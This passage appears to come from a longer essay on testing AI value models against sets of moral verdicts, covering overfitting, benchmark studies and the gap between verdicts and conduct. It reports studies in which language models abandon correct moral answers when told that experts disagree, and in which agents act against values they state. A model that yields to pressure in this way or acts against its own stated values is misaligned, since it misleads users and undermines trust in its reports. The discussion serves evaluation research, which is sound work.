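A value model can do well on a validation set and still fail on kinds of cases the set leaves out. Imagine one model that counts only harm to people and another that counts harm to any creature that can suffer. If every case in the validation set involves only people, the two models will give the same verdicts and get the same score, but they will disagree about factory farming. Holding back a random fifth of the cases wouldn't help, because those would involve only people too.

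Engineers can test for overfitting by leaving one kind of case out of training, such as cases about animals, and then testing the model on it. But success with animals would be limited evidence of how the model will judge the treatment of digital minds. Williamson's curves have a similar problem, since two equations can agree at every measured point and still give very different results far beyond those points.

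### Choosing the best of twenty models

As with the spam filters, the best score among many value models partly reflects luck. Suppose engineers have 20 models, each of which agrees with accepted verdicts 80% of the time in the long run, and test them all on 100 verdicts. The standard deviation of a single model's score, a measure of how far luck typically moves it, is:

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points

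A model that averages 80% has about a 4.7% chance of scoring 87% or more on 100 verdicts. If the scores of 20 such models are independent, the chance that at least one reaches 87% is about 62% (1 − 0.953²⁰), and the highest of the 20 scores averages about 87%. On another 100 verdicts, the model with the highest score would still average 80%.

Luck can also make the engineers choose the wrong model. Suppose one of the 20 models is really better than the rest and agrees with the verdicts 85% of the time. It would get the highest score outright in only about 27% of comparisons, because it has to beat the highest of the other 19 scores, which is likely to be inflated by luck.

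Using more verdicts reduces the problem. With 1,000 verdicts, the best of 20 equally good models would score a little over 82% on average. The inflation is also smaller if the models tend to make the same mistakes, as models built on the same language model probably do. A separate test set corrects the winner's score only if the engineers don't use the result to choose another model.

Philosophers who choose among many theories have a related problem. Weinberg (2016), in *Experimental Philosophy, Noisy Intuitions, and Messy Inferences*, imagines a device that tells acids from bases correctly 95% of the time and always repeats its answer for the same sample. A scientist uses it on 15 samples. She has one theory for each of the 32,768 possible patterns of acids and bases, all equally probable at the start. Only one theory matches all 15 readings, and the probability that it is true is 0.95¹⁵,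 or about 46%. The true theory is slightly more likely to be among those that mismatch one or two readings. A perfect match with fairly reliable verdicts may therefore be weak evidence for a moral theory if every other pattern of verdicts would have matched some rival theory.

### Why counting parameters is a poor guide

Counting a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, can be a misleading test for overfitting. Delphi had more than 6,000 parameters for each judgment it learned from. If it had behaved like Williamson's polynomials, it would have done terribly on new cases, but it matched more than nine in ten of the held-out labels.

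The number of parameters affects what a network can fit, but not which of the many possible fits it will learn. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained image-recognition networks on randomly assigned labels. The networks learned the labels almost perfectly, which they could do only by memorising them. Yet networks of the same size, trained on the real labels, did well on new images. The usual training methods seem to steer large networks towards patterns that carry over to new examples when such patterns exist. Delphi also started from a language model that had already learned a lot from other text.

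In some experiments, a network's errors on new examples rise as it nears the size needed to fit all its training data, then fall as it grows further, a pattern called double descent. Making a value model smaller could therefore make its predictions worse. The gap between a model's agreement with its training verdicts and with held-out ones is a more direct sign of memorisation than its size, though it doesn't measure bias that both sets of verdicts share.

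Williamson admits that counting parameters is a crude measure of flexibility even for simple equations. A wave has three parameters (height, frequency and starting point) and a cubic curve has four, but the wave is more flexible in practice, because at a high enough frequency it can pass through points that don't follow a wave pattern. He also argues that the success of AI systems is no reason for philosophers to give up simple theories, because those systems are built to predict, while philosophers want to understand. This is a fair defense of simple theories in philosophy, but it is less useful to engineers, who may only want accurate verdicts.

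### Verdicts that cannot all be right

Some moral verdicts conflict even though people reach them calmly and after much thought. The best-known examples come from population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people. In the table below, a well-being level of 0 means a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it, and a level of 1 or 2 means a life barely worth living.

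| World | Who exists | Total well-being |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million people at level 100 | 100 million |
| B | The same 1 million people at level 101, and 199 million others at level 1 | 300 million |
| Z | The same 200 million people as in B, all at level 2 | 400 million |

B seems better than A because it makes everyone in A better off and adds people whose lives are worth living. Z seems better than B because it has the same people, more total well-being and no inequality. But most people think A, with a million wonderful lives, is better than Z, with 200 million lives barely worth living. If Z is better than B and B is better than A, then Z must be better than A, unless "better than" can be circular. If it can't, at least one of the three judgments is wrong.

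The philosopher Derek Parfit used the term "repugnant conclusion" for the claim that, for any population with very good lives, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. In 1989, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng used a similar argument to prove that no theory can avoid this conclusion and also satisfy two principles much like the reasons given for preferring B to A and Z to B.

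A value model that gives each world a single rating can match at most two of the three verdicts, however many parameters it has. A model that compares worlds in pairs could match all three by ranking them in a circle, and would score higher. The two versions of the disease problem also reward contradiction, but a builder of a validation set can see that they differ only in wording, whereas each of the three verdicts here has a serious argument behind it. Weatherson makes the general point that many people's moral intuitions cannot all be acceptable, because no plausible theory covers them all.

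For decades, many philosophers rejected any theory that implied the repugnant conclusion. In 2021, Stéphane Zuber and more than twenty other researchers published a joint statement, *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?*, agreeing that a theory of population ethics can be adequate even if it implies the conclusion. They did not all agree that the conclusion is true. Engineers who accept the statement would have a reason to remove "A is better than Z" from the validation set, but not to replace it with the opposite verdict.

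### Is moral truth simple enough for this to work?

If moral particularists are right, a method that favors simple principles will treat some correct verdicts as errors. Particularists, such as the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, deny that morality consists of general principles. They think that a good person judges each case well, and that principles capture this good judgment only imperfectly. Greco contrasts them with "bullet biters", who choose a simple theory and accept its strange results.

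Hanson's method can support a complicated morality given enough evidence. With an error rate of 20%, each independent verdict that supports an exception makes it four times as probable relative to the plain principle. Two such verdicts give a factor of 16, and four give 256, which outweighs the philosopher's initial 50 to 1 preference for the plain principle. But if all four verdicts come from one shared prejudice, they count for little more than one. The dispute with particularists therefore depends heavily on how independent people's mistakes are and how probable a complicated morality was to begin with.

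A simple theory may also be attractive because of a bias. Williamson's *Contributions to Symposium on Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy* describes a mental shortcut in which people add up reasons as if they were weights on a scale. He thinks this gives wrong answers in some cases where reasons interact. A moral theory that always added reasons together would be pleasingly simple, but it would contain the same mistake.

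Another objection is that a preference for simplicity unfairly favors utilitarianism, which its supporters can state in one sentence. Hanson writes that distrust of intuitions "might, but need not" lead people to a theory that simple. Weatherson thinks it would be good news for utilitarians if no plausible rival were reasonably systematic. But utilitarianism is less simple than it sounds, because using it requires a way to measure happiness and compare it between people. Other theories, such as "never kill anyone" and "everything is permissible", are just as short, and hardly anyone would accept the second because it is short.

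The objection is more serious when people can choose the error rate to suit themselves. A utilitarian who assumes that intuitions are wrong 20% of the time can reject many awkward verdicts, while an opponent who assumes 5% has to keep them. Evidence about actual mistakes can narrow the range a little. For example, the reversals in Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study imply an error rate of at least 7% there. At exactly 7%, the factor in favor of the tourist exceptions would be about 177, and the philosopher should still accept them. To reject them, she would need evidence of a higher error rate or a specific reason to distrust verdicts about tourists.

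Greco's review of the book, *Timothy Williamson, Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy* (2025), is sympathetic to Williamson's case for simple theories. According to a comment on Leiter Reports' *Williamson "the bullet-biter"* (2025), Greco also emphasises a tension between Williamson's new account of philosophical data and his earlier account of evidence. Williamson had argued that a person's evidence consists of what she knows, so it cannot include anything false. He now says that philosophers should fit their theories to "data", some of which are false.

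The commenter thinks that Williamson can avoid contradicting himself only by relying heavily on this distinction, and that it has no real role in science or everyday life. Another disagrees and thinks Greco should have stressed more that there is no inconsistency. The distinction seems useful at least for a validation set, because an accepted verdict is one an engineer has recorded, and recording it doesn't make it true. But as a third commenter observes, the distinction also lets sceptics ask again why anyone should trust the data.

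One reader of the review wishes Greco had discussed suspending judgment. If a simple theory has an obvious counterexample and every more complicated theory has serious faults, a philosopher may reasonably accept none of them. A value model could likewise decline to rank worlds A and Z, but an agreement score that counts every unanswered case as a miss would penalise it.

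## Does a high score show that a model has learned the right values?

Suppose every verdict in a validation set is correct, and a value model matches 95% of them on cases it wasn't trained on. The model can then predict correct verdicts on cases of that kind. But people who say that someone has good values usually also mean that she has sensible reasons, sticks to a verdict when nothing relevant has changed, copes with hard cases and acts on what she says. A model can fall short in any of these ways and still score 95%.

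### The same verdict for different reasons

A model that reaches correct verdicts for bad reasons may get other cases wrong. Suppose one model treats breaking a promise as wrong only if it hurts someone, and another treats it as wrong in itself. They will agree about a man who promises to drive his friend to hospital and doesn't turn up, but they may disagree about a man who breaks a promise he made to a friend who has since died.

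*Agreement Is Not Alignment* compares people's reasons with those of seven language models on 500 ETHICS items, 100 from each of the dataset's five parts. Three people from a pool of five judged each item. In three of the parts, people and models also chose reasons for their judgments from fixed lists. In the commonsense part, for example, a person or model that called an act wrong could select one or more of ten principles, such as avoiding harm, telling the truth, keeping promises and showing respect.

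Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority verdict on 88% to 89% of items, and two people agreed with each other 88% of the time. The models' reasons differed more from people's. In the commonsense part, these three models cited respect in 26% of their choices, compared with 18% for people, and cited promises and truthfulness less often than people did. In one item from the deontology part, a driver says he doesn't have to pay at a toll booth because he stole the car. All the people and models rejected the excuse, but two of the three people classed it as irrelevant to the toll, while all the models classed it as morally wrong.

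This difference is easy to exaggerate, because people also disagree with one another about reasons. The study measures overlap by dividing the number of principles both judges chose by the number at least one of them chose. If one judge selects harm and respect and another selects harm and truthfulness, the overlap is one third. Where judges could choose only one reason, the overlap is the share of items on which they chose the same one.

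| Reasons compared | Two people | A person and a model | Two of the three leading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles, commonsense part | 0.420 | 0.350 | 0.687 |
| Principles, deontology part | 0.265 | 0.235 | 0.478 |
| What is wrong or right with the excuse, deontology part | 0.632 | 0.537 | 0.767 |
| Reason given, justice part | 0.727 | 0.648 | 0.760 |

By these measures, a model agreed with a person 83% to 89% as much as a second person did. The leading models agreed with one another more than people did, so getting the same explanation from three chatbots provides less independent support for it than a user might think. Claude and Gemini had almost the same agreement score, but Gemini's mix of reasons was considerably further from people's, which engineers could not have known from the verdicts alone.

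The study compares stated reasons, which may have little to do with how a model or a person reached a verdict. Most participants in Hauser and colleagues' trolley experiment could not explain their own verdicts, but we don't usually conclude that they had no moral values. A mismatch in stated reasons is therefore a warning, but not proof, that a model will judge new cases differently.

Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish two tasks that researchers often treat as one. The first is to predict P(*j* | *q*, *π*), the distribution of judgments *j* that a population *π* would give in answer to a moral question *q*. The second is to reach a judgment and justify it by validly deriving it from a moral theory and the relevant facts. A model could do the first perfectly without producing any valid justification. A model that applied utilitarianism flawlessly would do the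 second, but it would approve of pushing the man off the footbridge and so disagree with most of the people Hauser and colleagues asked. Even a valid justification doesn't show that a model has the right values, because the theory could be wrong.

### Grading the reasoning

*MoReBench* grades a model's written reasoning about a dilemma instead of its verdict. Fifty-three experts, most of them with doctorates, wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 scenarios. Each criterion has a weight from −3 to +3, with negative weights for things a good answer would avoid. A language model checks which criteria an answer meets. To test whether the criteria favored particular conclusions, experts wrote strong arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 scenarios. The two sets of arguments scored almost the same, 0.53 and 0.55.

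The benchmark's main results concern the reasoning that models write before their final answers. Across 14 models, this reasoning satisfied 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only 48% of those about explaining how competing considerations fit together. The differences between models are harder to interpret because companies with closed models usually release only a summary of the reasoning, and a longer text has more chances to mention a required point. In three of the five model families, the smallest model had the highest overall score.

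The low scores may be partly due to the task. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, point out that someone answering a dilemma has to select and organise a few considerations, whereas the experts were trying to list everything that mattered. They therefore had each model do the experts' task and write its own criteria for 100 of the scenarios. They then measured how much of the experts' lists these criteria covered.

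| Model | Score for an ordinary answer | Coverage of the experts' criteria when the model wrote its own list |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9 | 89.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2 | 88.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9 | 83.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5 | 86.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.4 | 81.2 |

In 100 scenarios chosen to favor the experts, the lists of 11 models contained 5,748 points that the experts had left out, while the experts' lists contained 2,542 that the models had missed. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the human rubrics did not meet MoReBench's own requirement of generality. Rewriting those rubrics raised the models' scores by about 18 points on average.

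This is good evidence that MoReBench underestimates how many relevant considerations models can identify, but weaker evidence that models reason well about them. Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, covered 81% of the experts' criteria, only 8 points less than Claude Opus 4.6, although its ordinary answers scored far lower. The most likely explanation is that listing considerations is easier than reasoning well about them. A student who can list every argument for and against euthanasia has not shown that she can tell when it would be justified. Zhu and Lazar themselves distinguish knowing the considerations from organising them into a sound answer.

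Kierans and colleagues think that MoReBench's second score, which corrects for length, rewards short answers that mention the right points without showing how those points lead to the conclusion. To assess that reasoning, graders would need to know which principles apply to a case and how to apply them correctly, and no shared dataset records this.

### Changes that should not affect a verdict

People's verdicts change with the order and wording of cases, so expecting perfect stability from a model would be unreasonable. But a score based on one version of each case doesn't measure how stable the model's verdicts are.

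Shaw and colleagues placed irrelevant passages (ten pleasant, ten neutral and ten unpleasant) before both clear moral cases and other cases, and the passages affected the models' answers to both. On MoralChoice's ambiguous cases, the passages moved the four models' probability of choosing an action by an average of 10 to 21 percentage points, up or down. On 500 everyday situations from the Norm Bank, unpleasant passages raised one small model's probability of answering "it's wrong" by 48 points. Neutral passages did not have this effect, so the extra text alone cannot explain it.

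Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help, and neither did letting one of them reason first. In one example, that model speculated that a bad experience with a roommate might have left the user in a poor mood. It seems to have been predicting what someone in that mood would do instead of judging what the user should do. But three of the four models had only 3 or 4 billion parameters, and the effects were consistently smaller for GPT-4.1, the largest.

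Claims about what other people think can have a similar effect. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, turned 2,000 ETHICS items into two-choice questions and tested nine models on them. They then repeated the questions with a note saying, without giving reasons, that experts or nearly everyone had chosen one of the answers. When the most forceful notes favored the wrong answer, the models changed 37% of their correct answers, ranging from 10% for Llama 3.1 70B to 68% for GPT-4o-mini.

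The models also corrected 37% of their wrong answers when the note favored the right one. On factual questions, they were more likely to make a correction (40%) than a new mistake (32%). Kim and Flanigan conclude that models cannot tell good moral pressure from bad. This conclusion is questionable because the models got only 50% of the moral questions right before they saw any note, the same as guessing. Other researchers have reported much higher scores on ETHICS, so the models may not have understood the reformatted questions. If their first answers had no connection with the labels, we would expect the models to change right and wrong answers equally often.

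The number of changed answers is still worrying. Even when a model had given a correct answer a probability above 90%, a misleading note changed it 41% of the time. It can be reasonable to reconsider a moral view after learning that all the experts reject it, but a user can claim that they do whether or not it is true. Instructing the models to judge independently reduced the share of correct answers they abandoned from 37% to 16%, but it also reduced the share of wrong answers they corrected from 37% to 17%.

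### Changes that should affect a verdict

A model that never changed its verdicts would pass every test of stability but miss changes in the facts. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) changed a few words in each of 30 short scenarios from earlier psychology studies to make its meaning very different. They asked 374 Americans and four language models to rate the acts from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Each person saw either the original scenarios or the altered ones.

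| Scenario and change | People's average rating | GPT-4o-mini's average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to *shame* him → to *shave* him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Campaigning to release *wrongfully* convicted prisoners → *rightfully* convicted ones | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Setting traps to kill stray *cats* → *rats* | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |

On the original scenarios, each model's ratings had a correlation of 0.97 to 0.99 with people's, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. On the altered scenarios, the correlation fell to between 0.46 and 0.64. The alterations moved the average rating by 2.2 points for people, 0.4 for GPT-4o-mini and about 1.2 for the two models that did best. One of those two, Centaur, had been trained on about 10 million human responses from psychology experiments, but its ratings were no closer to people's than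 those of the Llama model it was built from.

The correlation probably fell partly because people's ratings of the altered scenarios were closer together, which tends to lower a correlation. Some of the altered scenarios were also absurd, such as closing an elevator door before an elderly mosquito could get in. But shaving an elderly man is not absurd, and a model that rates it like a deliberate humiliation has misread the sentence. All four models are now old, and newer ones may well notice such changes. The result still shows that a near-perfect match on familiar cases can hide a basic failure. The models may have learned the verdicts that usually go with certain phrases.

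Training can also make a model's verdicts steadier without making them better. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small Gemma model on 156 dilemmas from classic literature. For each prompt, the model wrote eight arguments and compared them in pairs, and the training rewarded it for writing arguments that won. The researchers hoped that learning to argue better would also make the model judge better.

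After training, the model wrote more decisively, using "must" more often and "because" less often. Reversing the order of the options changed 6.6% of its verdicts on ambiguous cases from MoralChoice, down from 14.3% before training. But in a test based on everyday requests for advice, the model still sided with whichever person was telling the story in about 44% of cases, compared with 45% before. It also became slightly more likely to accept a user's description of a situation without question. When it had to pick the moral of a fable from five options, its accuracy fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

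The experiment tested only one small model, and the 3-point fall in accuracy is small. But the order effect fell by half with no sign of better judgment. An engineer who saw only the smaller order effect might easily have thought that the model's values had improved.

### Cases that divide people

A high score on clear cases is compatible with very different views about hard ones. Dickerson and colleagues found in their kidney study that models were much less divided than people, and they also compared how models and people rank patients. They described eight patients, each 30 or 70 years old, having one drink a month or five a day, and healthy or in remission from skin cancer. The models and 289 people chose between the patients in all 28 possible pairs.

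Every model agreed with people about which two patients should have the highest priority and which two the lowest, but they disagreed about the patients in between. People generally gave age more weight than drinking, but might still prefer an older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had a history of cancer. The two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Llama 3.3 70B always chose the lighter drinker.

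Simple arithmetic explains how models can agree on clear cases and differ so much on the others. Suppose a model gives each patient a total:

total = *w*₁ × youth + *w*₂ × sobriety + *w*₃ × health

Because the weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃ are all positive, a patient who is better than another in some respect and no worse in any will have the higher total, however large or small each weight is. A model that puts almost all its weight on age will therefore get 100% on such cases, and so will one that puts almost all its weight on drinking. The score shows that each model counts every feature in the right direction, but not how much weight each feature gets, and the choice between a young heavy drinker and an old abstainer depends on those weights.

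The models also matched people on the easy cases from Boerstler and colleagues' study of unstable verdicts, but in several of the contested cases, most models chose the patient whom most people had rejected. The models tended to give more weight to the years of life a transplant would add, while people gave more weight to how long a patient had waited.

This doesn't show that the models were wrong, because a model that sides with the minority when people are almost evenly split may still have good values. The models' certainty is more plausibly a fault, but the comparison is between many people and one model answering the same question many times, and a single person would also be more consistent than a crowd. Dickerson and colleagues reply that a hospital using a model would consult the same one repeatedly, so the model's near-certainty would hide real disagreement among the people the hospital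 served.

People also chose to flip a coin more often than models did. Hadi Hosseini, who led Dickerson and colleagues' study, suggests that people may do this because they don't want to be responsible for the decision. If so, models would not always improve by copying them, because some people would be flipping the coin to avoid blame rather than because the two patients have equally strong claims.

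Interviews give a better idea of what a dataset loses when it records only people's final choices. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) asked 20 Americans to explain how they would allocate kidneys. Half of them treated some features in ways that a simple weighted total cannot represent, for example by counting a feature only beyond a threshold. Four changed opinions they had given earlier in the interview. Six were unsure of some decisions, and some of them said they might decide differently if they knew more about the patients.

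Training on people's choices narrows the gap but does not close it. Dickerson and colleagues trained four models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people and tested them on further decisions by the same people. The best of the four, Qwen 3 14B, improved from 58% to 77% accuracy, about the same as a simple decision tree fitted to the same data. When flipping a coin was also allowed, the trained models learned to do it, but mostly in the wrong cases. More than 60% of their coin flips were in cases where people had picked an option, and they picked an option in more than 75% of the cases where people had flipped a coin.

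### From verdicts to conduct

All of these tests score what a model writes. When MoralChoice asks a model which of two actions it would take, the model only has to name one. About 41% of MoReBench's scenarios put the model in the position of an agent, such as a research system that could bend the reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children, but the model doesn't carry out any of the actions it writes about.

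AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking a series of actions, can probably score well on ethics tests and still act wrongly, just as a person can pass an ethics exam and still steal from her employer. One reason is that the moral issue is explicit in a test question, while an agent has to notice it among hundreds of other details. Kierans and colleagues observe that current tests cover only the features their designers thought of, and that there is no general method for identifying the relevant features of a new situation. Another reason is that a model sacrifices nothing by giving the right verdict in a test, whereas an agent may have to leave its task unfinished to avoid doing something wrong.

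An agent that rarely acts against its own moral verdicts will still probably do so at least once if it makes enough decisions. Suppose an agent scores 100% on a test of its verdicts but acts against them in 1% of the decisions that raise a moral issue. If the lapses are independent, the chance of at least one in 200 such decisions is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%.

Some evidence suggests that language models don't reliably act on the values they state. Shaw and colleagues cite two 2025 studies, one by Shen, Clark and Mitra and one by Li, Shirado and Das, that found a gap between the values models state and those their actions express. They also cite 2026 research in which internal representations related to desperation seemed to drive a model towards unethical actions. A test of calm, tidy questions might never activate those representations.

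Kierans and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Nunes and colleagues that gave models one questionnaire about abstract values and another about concrete wrongs. The models answered each questionnaire consistently, but their judgments of the concrete wrongs conflicted with the abstract values they had endorsed. If the principles a model endorses don't predict its verdicts on described cases, those verdicts may not predict its actions either.

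A model's answer can contradict the reasoning it wrote just before. Kim and Flanigan examined 500 cases in which a model reasoned briefly and then gave the wrong answer suggested by a misleading note. In 16% of the moral cases and 35% of the factual ones, the reasoning had reached the correct conclusion. More often, the note had distorted the reasoning. Another language model classified the cases, so these percentages are approximate.

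How much this matters depends on what the value model is for. If it only rates the actions of other systems, testing its verdicts comes close to testing how it will behave in use. Its ratings may still be wrong if an agent's account of its actions leaves something out. If the same language model also acts as an agent, its agreement score is much less direct evidence of how it will behave.

### Why a low score tells us more than a high one

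Scores on clear cases can still help identify bad models. Dickerson and colleagues found that models that disagreed about difficult trade-offs still matched people's judgments on cases where nearly everyone agreed. If one model fails clear cases that the others pass, its failure therefore needs explaining.

A low score can be much stronger evidence about a model's values than a high score. Suppose engineers think a new model is as likely to have good values as bad ones. Suppose also that 98% of models with good values would score at least 95% on a set of clear cases, and 60% of models with bad values would too. If the new model scores at least 95%, the probability that it has good values rises from 50% to about 62%, whereas a lower score reduces it to about 5%.

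As models get better at predicting accepted verdicts, engineers learn less from a high score. If 95% of models with bad values could pass, a pass would raise the probability that a model has good values from 50% to only 51%. A failure would still lower it from 50% to 29%.

A low score can also have causes other than the model's values. GPT-4o got 49% on Kim and Flanigan's moral questions before any pressure, but it would be strange to conclude that it was only guessing. Engineers should read some of the failures before blaming the model's values, because a confusing question or an unusual answer format could have caused them.

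A high score on new cases shows that the model is not guessing and has not merely memorised its training cases. If it matches the moral intuitions on all 300 cases drawn at random from a larger collection, its error rate across that collection is probably below 1%, because a model with a 1% error rate would have only about a 5% chance of a perfect result. This applies only to cases of the same kind, asked in the same way.

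A high score rules out only the faults that the cases in the set can reveal. Nine of Dickerson and colleagues' 14 original choices were between patients who differed in only one respect. These were enough to show that Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred patients with fewer dependents, the opposite of what most people chose. They could not have shown that the DeepSeek models would put youth ahead of everything else, because that appears only when other factors favor the older patient.

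## Can the set of verdicts be made good enough to test against?

Engineers who distrust a set of verdicts can try to improve it by letting the judges reconsider, discounting the intuitions most likely to be biased, choosing cases more carefully, or overturning individual verdicts. Each repair helps with only some faults. For example, asking judges to reconsider can remove contradictions between their verdicts but may leave a mistake that all the verdicts share.

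### Letting judges think again

People may contradict themselves about similar cases because they never see the cases side by side. *Fallible but improvable* (2026) reports experiments on what people do with a second chance to respond. In the main experiment, 1,313 people rated five pairs of cases on a six-point scale. The researchers regarded the two cases in each pair as morally equivalent, so a consistent person would rate both the same. The two ratings differed in 62% of first responses.

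That figure counts even a one-point difference. When the ratings did differ, the average gap was about 1.7 points, so many of the inconsistencies were fairly small. The researchers added up the gaps in each person's five pairs to get an inconsistency score from 0 to 25. Participants then rated the cases again in one of three ways:

| Second round | Average score, first round | Average score, second round | Average reduction per person | Inconsistent pairs fully resolved |
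|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases on separate screens | 5.11 | 3.68 | 23% | 38% |
| Both cases on one screen | 5.10 | 2.98 | 38% | 52% |
| Both on one screen, with a prompt about consistency | 5.26 | 2.82 | 48% | 51% |

The average score across all pairs fell in every group, so chance does not fully explain the improvement. Chance alone would make some inconsistent pairs look better the second time, but it would also make some consistent pairs look worse. Showing the cases together worked significantly better than repeating them separately. Prompting people with their first ratings and asking whether these were consistent did not add a statistically significant improvement.

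At least a third of all pairs were still inconsistent after the second round. Some people recognised an inconsistency openly and kept it, while others removed one without recognising it. In *Do people better recognize inconsistencies in others' moral judgments than their own?* (2025), Luptakova, Galizzi and colleagues report that people in two UK samples spotted inconsistency more readily in other people's moral judgments than in their own. The researchers, who include Alex Voorhoeve, suggest asking others to scrutinise our moral views, according to LSE's *New paper by Alex Voorhoeve and colleagues in Psychological and Behavioural Science* (2025). It might therefore help if a dataset builder had one worker look for conflicts in another's verdicts and send them back to that worker.

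Showing people both cases side by side is mainly a remedy for framing and order effects. It may work better than telling them to reflect, which did not reduce order effects in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 2015 study. But it can make verdicts consistent without making them correct. Someone who condemns pushing a man off a bridge but excuses dropping him through a trapdoor could resolve the conflict by excusing both. And if the researchers are wrong to call two cases equivalent, showing them together may lead people to ignore a real difference.

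### Discounting the intuitions most open to bias

Repeating a question won't expose a bias that most people share, but knowing what causes the bias might. Huemer (2008), in *Revisionary Intuitionism*, accepts that evolution, culture, emotion and self-interest distort many moral intuitions, though he is a moral realist who thinks all moral knowledge rests on intuition. He argues that each of these causes pushes verdicts in a predictable direction, so people can check whether a particular verdict is one that a bias would have produced. He proposes four rules:

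- Rely on a large body of intuitions that fit together, and put little weight on any single one.
- Avoid intuitions that few people share, that belong to one culture, or that approve of one's own society's practices and condemn those of others.
- Distrust intuitions that favor behavior likely to help people reproduce, especially if they clash with other intuitions.
- Distrust intuitions that favor oneself.

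Huemer defends the first rule with an example. Six witnesses to a robbery, who have not talked to each other, each give a detective the getaway car's license plate number. Two give the same number, and the other four give four different ones. Most of the witnesses are wrong, but the detective can still be confident in the matching number, because the odds against two people inventing the same wrong number are about 145 million to one. Likewise, he argues, if only a third of our intuitions were accurate, we might still find them, since the accurate ones would fit together and the others mostly would not.

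The example works because there are billions of possible license plates and the witnesses have not conferred. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so wrong verdicts on the same case always agree. Many separate verdicts that fit one principle are better evidence than agreement on a single case, but the verdicts of people who grew up in the same culture are not independent. The first rule is therefore much better at removing scattered errors than shared ones, and Huemer needs the other three to remove the errors that remain.

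Engineers could apply those three rules by giving suspect labels less weight. The choice of weight can decide which model wins. Recall the two models from the discussion of bodily force. Model A matched all 10 labels that depended on force and 84 of the other 90, while model B matched 2 and 87. If each suspect label counts for *w* and every other label counts for 1, the weighted scores are:

A: (84 + 10*w*) / (90 + 10*w*)  B: (87 + 2*w*) / (90 + 10*w*)

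The scores are equal when *w* is 0.375. The engineers would choose model A at any higher weight and model B at any lower one, and Huemer's rules don't settle whether bodily force deserves a weight of 0.3 or 0.5. The engineers should at least report the result for several weights, and choose those weights before they see how the models did.

Huemer also thinks that how far to trust an intuition depends on how general it is. Intuitions about particular cases arouse more emotion, and evolution and culture are more likely to have influenced them. Very general principles mostly avoid these biases, but people accept them too easily because they think only of typical examples. He trusts "formal" intuitions most. These limit how judgments can fit together, without saying what is good or bad. For example, if one option is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then the first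 must be better than the third. The three verdicts on worlds A, B and Z conflict because together they break this rule.

Nearly every label in a validation set is a verdict on a particular case, so applying this ranking strictly would leave little of the set. The formal intuitions are still useful, because engineers can check a model against them without trusting any label. But people's verdicts may break these rules. In an example adapted from Huemer, one act would take 1 unit of well-being from Ann and give Bob 2, while another would take 1 from Bob and give Ann 2. Someone who thinks it wrong to harm one person for another's slightly greater benefit may call each act wrong. Yet doing both seems permissible, since it leaves Ann and Bob each 1 unit better off. A model that gave all three verdicts would match that person but violate another of Huemer's formal rules, that if two acts are each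 wrong, doing both is wrong.

### Debiasing, justifying and selecting cases

Cecchini and colleagues reject the idea that general moral intuitions are less biased than particular ones. They would collect intuitions at every level of generality, because general ones tend to be vague and particular ones can test them. To set the values of AI systems under their programme, researchers first collect confident moral intuitions in experiments designed to reduce bias. They then look for reasons that would justify those intuitions, and discard or refine the poorly justified ones. Finally, political institutions decide between the conflicting views that remain.

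For the first step, they cite evidence that drawing people's attention to how a problem is framed reduces framing effects, and that seeing pictures of admired Black Americans reduces implicit racial bias. They are only "moderately optimistic" about such methods. They also admit that debiasing assumes some moral norms, such as respect for human dignity, and argue that nobody can avoid assuming a few. That seems right, but it means the builders' own values enter the set before anyone gives a verdict.

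The third step deals with what they call a reasonable intuition conflict, in which two intuitions support opposing cooperative views of how to use AI, both are provably unbiased, and both have compelling reasons behind them. For example, some people think self-driving technology should mainly improve public transport, so that people can travel whatever their income, while others stress the freedom that private cars provide. A validation set could mark such cases as disputed instead of choosing a side. Requiring both intuitions to be provably unbiased is too demanding, though, because experimenters can rule out particular biases but not every bias.

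Powers suggests selecting cases rather than verdicts. Using only correct verdicts would solve the problem, but Powers notes that this amounts to telling ethicists to get better at ethics. Powers would instead give priority to cases that a simple rule can generate and that call for the same kind of evaluation. The rule "Someone can harm one person to save many" generates both the switch and footbridge cases. It would need extra clauses about tractors to generate Kamm's cases with a trolley and a tractor, so a theory that gets those cases wrong may not need revising.

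This is a sensible guard against overfitting, and it helps engineers write a balanced set because they can vary one part of the rule at a time. But simple cases can have wrong labels. "A husband overrules his wife about money" is a simple rule for generating cases, and most of Kant's contemporaries would probably have approved of the husband's conduct. Powers admits that there is no precise test for when a rule is too complicated, and that some complicated cases may matter a great deal. Hospital decisions, for example, are often both complicated and important.

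### Revising the verdicts by reflective equilibrium

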